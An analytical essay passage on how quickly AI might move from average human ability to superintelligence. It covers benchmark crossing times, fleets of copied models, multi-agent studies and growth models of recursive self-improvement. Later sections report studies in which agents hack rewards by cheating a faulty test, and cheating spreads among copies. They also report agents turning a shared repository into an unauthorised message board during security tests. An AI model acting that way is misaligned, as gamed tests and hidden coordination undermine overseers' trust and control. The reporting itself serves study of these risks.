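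The other board games have poorer records. Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on experts' guesses for the lower end of the human range. For the upper end she used AlphaGo's 2017 victory over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its own data "somewhat unreliable". The program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, withdrew because of illness after six draws.

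In StarCraft, a strategy video game, AI may not have reached the level of the best human players by the end of the period studied. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the period when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. The period also starts in 1998 with the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

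ImageNet is the one case where machines crossed the human range quickly, but that range is unusually narrow. The task is to name what is in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the lower end at 81 per cent, the median score of five people who took the test. The upper end is the score of one annotator who had learnt the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody competes at sorting ImageNet photographs, so no one knows what a champion would score. The range may be comparable to the gap in chess between a beginner and someone who has spent a few weeks at a club.

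The range of human performance is even narrower in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the retina, yet machines took much longer to cross it. The first algorithm, in 1996, already performed close to the level of the average ophthalmologist, and Google's matched eight ophthalmologists in 2016. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the crossing time as about ten years, but these dates are twenty years apart. Success on a benchmark also did not guarantee success in clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51 and 86 per cent of the cases they should have, and most did no better than human graders.

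In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tried to reconcile these figures with Yudkowsky's scale. He considered the possibility that people vary greatly only at things the brain did not evolve to do, such as chess or long multiplication, and hardly at all at seeing and moving. But he pointed out that driving doesn't fit this theory. It relies on seeing and moving, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

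AI Impacts concluded that narrow skills take "on the order of decades" to cross, with the warning that most of its cases are board games. It also warned that past crossing times would be a worse guide if machines began to improve in a new way or at a new pace. The pace has in fact changed a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, because budgets and algorithms are growing too. Forty-nine years of growth at the slower rate multiplies computing power by about 400 million:

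1.5^49 ≈ 4 × 10^8

When computation grows tenfold a year, the same multiplication takes less than nine years. This rough conversion leaves out the better algorithms that chess programmers found along the way, which would lengthen the nine years, and other fields may need more or less computation than chess. But it shows how machines could take half a century to cross a range of human performance in one period and a few years to cross an equally wide range in another.

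### Sudden jumps

A machine might also leap over much of the human range in a single step. To find out how common such leaps are in technology, AI Impacts looked for *discontinuities*, which it measures in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the example of a technology that has been improving by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

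*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. One was the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be rarer in technology as a whole. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. Grace notes that chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, although the trend before it covered just two years of contests.

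Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. In three years, programs tested on ImageNet went from performing worse than an untrained person to performing better than a practised one. There was no discontinuity on this measure because the trend was already steep.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that general AI will bring an unusually sudden jump in progress. It finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open. One argument is that an AI cannot replace a worker until its weakest necessary skill is good enough. By then its other skills may be far above human level, so the employer gets a large improvement all at once. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strong skills before it can work alone, as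 drivers do with satellite navigation.

Grace's later data make the argument look stronger than that reply suggests. Four of the ten big jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. An AI that could do all but one part of a job might cause a similar jump when it mastered the last part, even if each of its abilities had improved steadily.

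### Mathematics and medicine since 2025

The recent record in mathematics looks quite different from that in chess. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people were mocking the leading models because they could not multiply reliably. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, level with the world's best school pupils. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

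That proof was one of several major results within seven weeks. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of practical reach, and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an unreleased Anthropic model. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that its main ideas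 were "entirely generated by AI".

No mathematician who tried these problems had solved them, but a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve. OpenAI's October release partly addresses this complaint. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems posed. The paper puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

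In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test with a public model. They chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. Every solution had to pass the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems with known answers, was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent and solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. It had revised the problem set between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but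 the revision could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

One model scored 98 per cent on one hard mathematics test and 3 per cent on another. The low score does not show that people are ahead, because nobody had solved any of that test's 68 problems when it was set. A fair comparison would give leading mathematicians the same $300 per problem as the model, which buys a few hours of their time. They would probably solve very few in those hours, but might solve many in ten years. The best human performance in mathematics therefore depends on how much time people are given.

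Scores are also rising quickly outside mathematics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced a set of expert questions from many disciplines, reported a best score of 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although that model could use tools. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system with physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

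The physicians were generalists, and a real hospital would send a very hard case to a specialist in the suspected disease. The study shows that the machine performs well above a typical doctor, but not whether it would beat the best specialist for each case. Similarly, the exam's questions come from so many fields that no single person could answer most of them, so a system can outscore every individual overall and still do worse than the right expert on many questions.

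### Work that a program can mark

A computer can check whether an attempt at a board game or a formal proof succeeded, which may explain much of this progress. Developers can train a model on a huge number of its own attempts, all marked automatically. One version of AlphaGo learnt entirely by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Practice on that scale is slow and expensive when a person has to judge each attempt.

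Software is a good test of this explanation because testers can judge the same kind of work in two ways. A program can check whether the code runs and passes its tests, or the person responsible for the project can decide whether to accept the change, based also on whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to maintain. Machines do very well by the first standard. Genewein and colleagues mention a port of the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The coding company Cognition designed its benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 (2026) around the second standard, and the best score in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026 was 49.1 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2.

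About half the changes still fell short of what a maintainer would accept. The best programmers probably do better, though maintainers don't accept all of their changes either. The result also fits the explanation based on automatic marking, but the tasks in FrontierCode may just be harder.

AI is also further from mastering computer use than mathematics, even though a program can often check the result. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Automatic checking evidently isn't enough for mastery by itself. Scores also depend on the set-up, sometimes more than on the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for its provider, according to an October 2026 report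 in EconoTimes. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure.

Machines might also seem to pass from average to best human performance mostly in work that programs can grade, because superhuman ability is so hard to confirm elsewhere. Long, open-ended work is especially hard to measure. Someone who runs a laboratory for ten years decides which questions are worth asking and drops most of them, whereas OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed. The best humans probably still lead at long, open-ended work, but there is little evidence because almost every benchmark consists of predefined tasks.

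### From single tasks to general ability

A machine can beat the world champion at chess and still rank below people on Yudkowsky's scale because it can do only a few things, a point *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes about narrow AI generally. The claim that superintelligence follows soon after AGI concerns all fields together, so the time a machine takes to pass from average to best human performance in one field does not measure how fast that transition would be.

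Suppose there are ten fields, and a machine needs three years in each to get from average to best human performance. It reaches the average level in a new field every year, beginning in year 0. By year 8 it is at least average in nine fields, which many people would call AGI, and it has passed the best humans in six of them. It passes the best humans in the last field in year 12. Getting from AGI to the smartest-human threshold therefore takes four years, although each field takes only three. If the last field needs thirty years instead, it takes thirty-one.

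In this example, the fields that the machine crossed early add nothing to the wait. Chess is a real case, because its 49 years were over by 2006. The time from AGI to superintelligence depends only on the fields that remain when AGI arrives, and most of all on the slowest of them, so neither the decades in AI Impacts' table nor the fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4 can be used as an estimate of it.

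Unlike the old game programs, a single model can now work in many fields. Better chess programs did nothing for draughts, but a better language model tends to improve at mathematics, programming and medicine together. This should bring the crossings closer together than the history of separate programs would suggest, though they still don't coincide. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software on Epoch AI's capability indices. Its overall score is 166, against 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's two subjects is wider than the four-point overall gap between the two models.

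## Reaching superhuman performance through speed, copying and numbers

A developer whose model is only as good as an average expert can still get superhuman results by running it faster or running many copies at once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names both possibilities and a third. A *speed superintelligence* is much like Vinge's weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

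Bostrom illustrates speed with a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four years of work would take about three and a half hours. He illustrates quality with the advantage that people have over other animals. He also thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, numbers or quality) could eventually build the other two, so a developer who achieved superintelligence through numbers alone might get a cleverer mind later.

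### What software can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more or better computing:

- Faster input and output. A language model can already take in several books in seconds.
- Faster internal processing. Extra chips can speed up a chain of reasoning or let the model explore more lines of thought at the same time.
- A larger working memory, and the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet.
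- Independence from any particular machine. A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Lossless copying. A developer can duplicate a system along with everything it has learnt, and can start, pause and restore the copies at will.
- Shared experience. One copy's records can train the others, and identical copies can pool what they learn directly.

Copying matters most because it can quickly increase the number of workers. Each new surgeon takes a decade or more to train, but a company could have twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

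Genewein and colleagues note that shared experience does not always teach a system how to decide, because a record of someone else's decisions may leave out what caused them. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication may be an advantage for people, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form such ideas.

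### The arithmetic of more workers

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times).

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

If we round that rate down to tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. For every copy a company can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

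The hardware rate is the best supported of the three, with six decades of data. The spending rate is based on only the past decade and holds only as long as investors keep increasing their budgets. Estimates of yearly algorithmic improvement range from a factor of three to about six. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the other two rates continue, effective compute grows by a factor of 22.5 a year. If algorithms improve threefold and spending stops growing, the factor is 4.5. After six years, effective compute would be about 130 million times today's level at the higher rate and about 8,000 times at the lower rate.

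Even the pessimistic case makes today's AI cheap. Genewein and colleagues round 4.5 down to four and apply it to a job that costs $1 billion in computing now:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 4^6 ≈ $244,000

After ten years, the same job costs just under $1,000. If costs fell only threefold a year, it would still cost $1.4 million after six years. Since 2023, actual prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by between five and thirteen times a year, faster than the fourfold rate used here, although some of that fall comes from competition between sellers. But the calculation applies only to a job of fixed difficulty. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders may both spend their savings on more runs, so their total spending would not fall.

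Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates the growth in the number of AI workers directly. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold. A company with 10,000 AI workers would then have millions two years later:

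10,000 × 25 × 25 = 6,250,000

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, which would turn 10,000 researchers into about 10,800.

The weak point is the tenfold figure, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take mainly from the price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on one broad exam. That price fell 500-fold in under three years. Part of the fall reflects cheaper chips, which the 2.5-fold figure may already count, though MacAskill and Moorhouse also derive a similar figure from trends in training. If better software cut running costs only threefold a year, the 10,000 workers would become 562,500 after two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a further threefold gain from improvements made after the main training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic. Combined with the original tenfold figure, this would make the yearly growth 75-fold and the workforce 56 million. The plausible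 answers differ by a factor of a hundred after only two years, and all of them assume that the growth in computing continues.

### Work that cannot be split

Suppose that a project takes one worker 100 weeks, and that five of those weeks consist of steps that have to happen in order. A million workers can cut the other 95 weeks to almost nothing, but the project still takes five weeks. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work is sequential and N workers divide the rest, then

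speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With *s* at 5 per cent, a million workers are only twenty times as fast as one. Faster thinking can shorten the sequential work that extra workers cannot shorten. Copies that each think ten times as fast would cut the five weeks to half a week, unless the team spends those weeks waiting for an experiment.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much this matters for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and total computing for both. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every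 kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that teams will help less as models improve.

The fixed computing budget makes teams look worse than they would in practice. Each member of a team had less computing power and spent some of it on messages. A company that bought more chips for every extra copy would probably lose less performance.

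Communication still gets harder as the number of agents grows. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Large human organisations cope by adding layers of managers, each of whom passes on a summary. Genewein and colleagues think AI collectives could manage with fewer layers, since an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee. But Kim and colleagues point out that an agent still has to compress what it knows into a message, which loses some of the information.

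### Copies that share the same errors

Averaging many people's guesses works well because their errors partly cancel. How well it works depends on how closely the errors agree. If every guess has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* guesses has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging a million guesses makes the typical error a thousand times smaller if the errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.9, it reduces the typical error by only 5 per cent, and adding more guesses would barely help.

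Real models are close to the bad case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors in repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, and errors from different models 0.37 to 0.60. Mixing models therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.6, averaging a million guesses still cuts the typical error by only 23 per cent. Voting does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)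 found that the errors of more accurate models coincide more often.

Identical copies can also get in each other's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 copies of an OpenAI model one job each and a choice of two servers, one able to process six jobs per round and the other two. When the agents could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. In a related test, agents running on two models spread out their requests when each agent was given a different number, with no instruction on how to use it. People seem to spread out more readily on their own. In a traffic experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*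 (2026), 129 of 240 human participants kept their average journey under an hour, and none of the AI agents did.

A human organisation avoids some of these problems because its chemists and accountants have spent years learning different things. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial. The "chemist" and the "accountant" are usually the same general model with different instructions, so the team gains mostly from working in parallel. Developers could train real specialists and copy them, but how much this would add is unknown.

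### How teams of agents go wrong

Teams can also do worse than a single agent because no one is looking after the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a manager that divided up the work and eight programmers that could not message one another. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

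With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Team members tested the complete program less often, found fewer of its failures and more often did nothing about those they found. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety.

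Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different user and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four simulated settings, a team with one agent per user got worse results overall than a single agent that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. As teams in this setting grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

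These teams had conflicting interests, which copies inside one company need not have. Better organisation also removed much of the damage. With a leader instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. A team's poor result may therefore reflect its management more than the limits of what many copies of the model could achieve together.

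Bad habits are harder to manage because copies learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it, and the rules forbade agents to write code just to pass it. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated.

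Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent within three rounds, but only to 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the result does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But if a company runs a million copies of one model, every copy has the same weaknesses, and the company's shared records can spread a fault as quickly as a discovery.

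### Teams that beat their best member

In other studies, teams do better than single agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated consultancies and software firms on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical guidelines. The teams scored higher than a single agent on business goals and lower on ethics. Part of their business advantage may have come from ignoring the guidelines, so this is weak evidence of greater skill.

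Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. They put three models from different developers in a team and let it work out, from 15 practice problems, how to divide roles and run discussions. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7 per cent. Its strongest member scored 48.8 per cent alone, and 58.7 per cent with about as much computing as the whole team. Picking the right answer whenever any member working alone had found it would have scored only 59.0 per cent, so the team solved problems that none of them had solved. On one of these problems, one model found the central idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and a third checked the reasoning.

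The team gained most where its members could tell good reasoning from bad. On three sets of knowledge and logic questions, a second team produced at least one correct answer 87.9 per cent of the time but chose a correct one only 72.8 per cent of the time. Each team combined different models. These were fairly weak, because stronger models already solved too many of the problems to leave room for improvement. How much identical copies of a strong model would gain is still unknown.

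Large groups of agents can organise themselves. Pappu and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests turned a shared software repository into an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 took part, and one agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters. Many of OpenAI's agents also worked together on the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Neither case included a comparison with one agent working alone, so we can't tell how much using many agents helped.

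### Would a million average experts amount to a superintelligence?

For work that divides into many pieces and has answers that are easy to check, they probably would. Suppose that each copy has only a one in 100,000 chance of solving a certain problem. The chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Despite the shared errors described above, running many copies can still help in a search that needs only one success. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found almost no correlation between copies' errors after accounting for the typical error on each question. Repeated attempts therefore vary enough for such a search, but they vary around the same mistake, so averaging them helps little. Finding software flaws is one such search, and Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project that found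 and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

A search by many copies fails if every copy lacks the necessary idea, or if nobody can tell the right answer from the many wrong ones. Adding copies also helps little with work in which each step depends on the last. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on every move. Legal strategy, statecraft and choosing which scientific questions to pursue involve all of these difficulties. A million average experts working on them might confidently agree on the same mediocre plan.

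Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would be a superintelligence. That claim depends heavily on speed, which helps with sequential tasks where adding more copies does not. They still consider it an open question how much more intelligent a collective of identical models can become than its members. On present evidence, such a fleet would be superhuman in many fields but ordinary in others, so it would not meet a standard that covers virtually all tasks.

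Such a fleet could still do most of a country's bookkeeping without being smarter than the best accountant. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on both how skilled agents are and how well they coordinate. If so, the largest effects on work could come when companies learn to manage such fleets well.

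## AI that improves AI

A company with many AI workers could have them do AI research and help build the model that replaces them. If the new model is a better researcher, it can build a better successor in turn. This process is called recursive self-improvement. It might cause an acceleration known as an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes as compressing years of advances into months or less. Progress may not accelerate, however, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Most of the dispute is about whether the gains in research ability outweigh this growing difficulty.

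### From Good's argument to Bostrom's ratio

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

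These steps make it plausible that a better machine could be built, but they don't show how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. A machine slightly better than its makers at design might spend ten years on a successor that was only slightly better again. Good also assumed more than he needed, because a machine that surpassed everyone at designing AI could start the same process even if it was hopeless at poetry and law.

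Chalmers split the argument into premises that critics could attack one at a time. The first is that before long there will be AI as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is such AI, AI+, which surpasses the most intelligent human, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that if there is AI+, the far more intelligent AI++ will follow soon after that. By "soon" he meant within decades, so his argument allows for a fairly slow passage from one level to the next.

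Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. His examples are disasters, disinclination (people or machines may not want to build a successor) and active prevention, such as a ban. A growing shortage of good ideas is not a defeater in this sense, but if ideas run short too quickly, the step from AI+ to AI++ fails.

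To support that step, Chalmers proposed that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. That takes 73 years if a generation lasts a year, and about six years if it lasts a month. But if each gain is half the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

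Chalmers thought his proposal was, if anything, too modest. He suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability had let Turing design a computer, where an average human would have designed nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) replies that this is a single example from the first years of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern lasts through many generations of machines. The paper also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. The loop depends on design ability, which need not rise in step with general intelligence.

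Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. At first people supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system supplies most of it, and any improvement in the system also increases the effort available for the next one. In his worked example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

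The ratio is true by definition, so Bostrom's case depends on his reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. One is that engineers who had just made the first computer copy of a human brain could quickly simplify it to run faster. Another is that developers could give a system far more data to learn from. Thorstad finds both plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom conceded that improvements to copied brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

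### A growth model of the loop

Economists have a model that makes both parts of Bostrom's ratio more precise. It comes from work by Charles Jones in 1995 on the growth of technology in general. Applied to AI, it says that software improves at the rate

g = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. In the simplest reading, A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI workers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises.

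The situation changes once AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research labour, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives r > 1 as the condition for hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. It calls the evidence inconclusive on whether software research meets this condition.

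The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of software | Months taken if β = 0.5 (r = 2) | Months taken if β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6 | 17 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 24 |
| First ten together | About 40 | About 295 |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes only 0.71 times as long. Adding up all the doublings, without end, gives a finite total:

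12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

The formula gives an infinite value for A at that date. When β is 1.25, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Software still improves a thousandfold, but over nearly 25 years instead of little more than three.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but this does not rule out an explosion, because the workforce may grow faster than the difficulty does.

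The model uses the same λ at every scale, so going from one million to two million researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from ten to twenty. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. The paper still expects that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. But if λ falls as the workforce grows, r can start above 1 and drop below it, even if the difficulty of finding ideas doesn't change.

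### Why growth would level off before the formula diverges

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Software must have a limit, since no program will make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. As software approaches that limit, growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. The formula can still describe the steep part well, and that part may cover a huge range of abilities.

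Projecting such curves forward can be misleading, as it was for world population. Thorstad describes a model from 1960, when population growth had been accelerating, that projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Ord adds a limit that most models of the loop leave out. He calls it the *generation time*, which is the time from using one system for research to having the next one ready to take its place. The growth formula assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but in practice developers may first have to train and test a new model, which can take months.

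Models of self-improvement can give very different results depending on whether improvement happens in steps or continuously. If a system starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, it reaches 2, then 6, then 42, then 1,806. Its level always stays finite because it makes a finite number of finite gains in any finite period. If the same rule applies continuously, the level goes to infinity within the length of a single generation.

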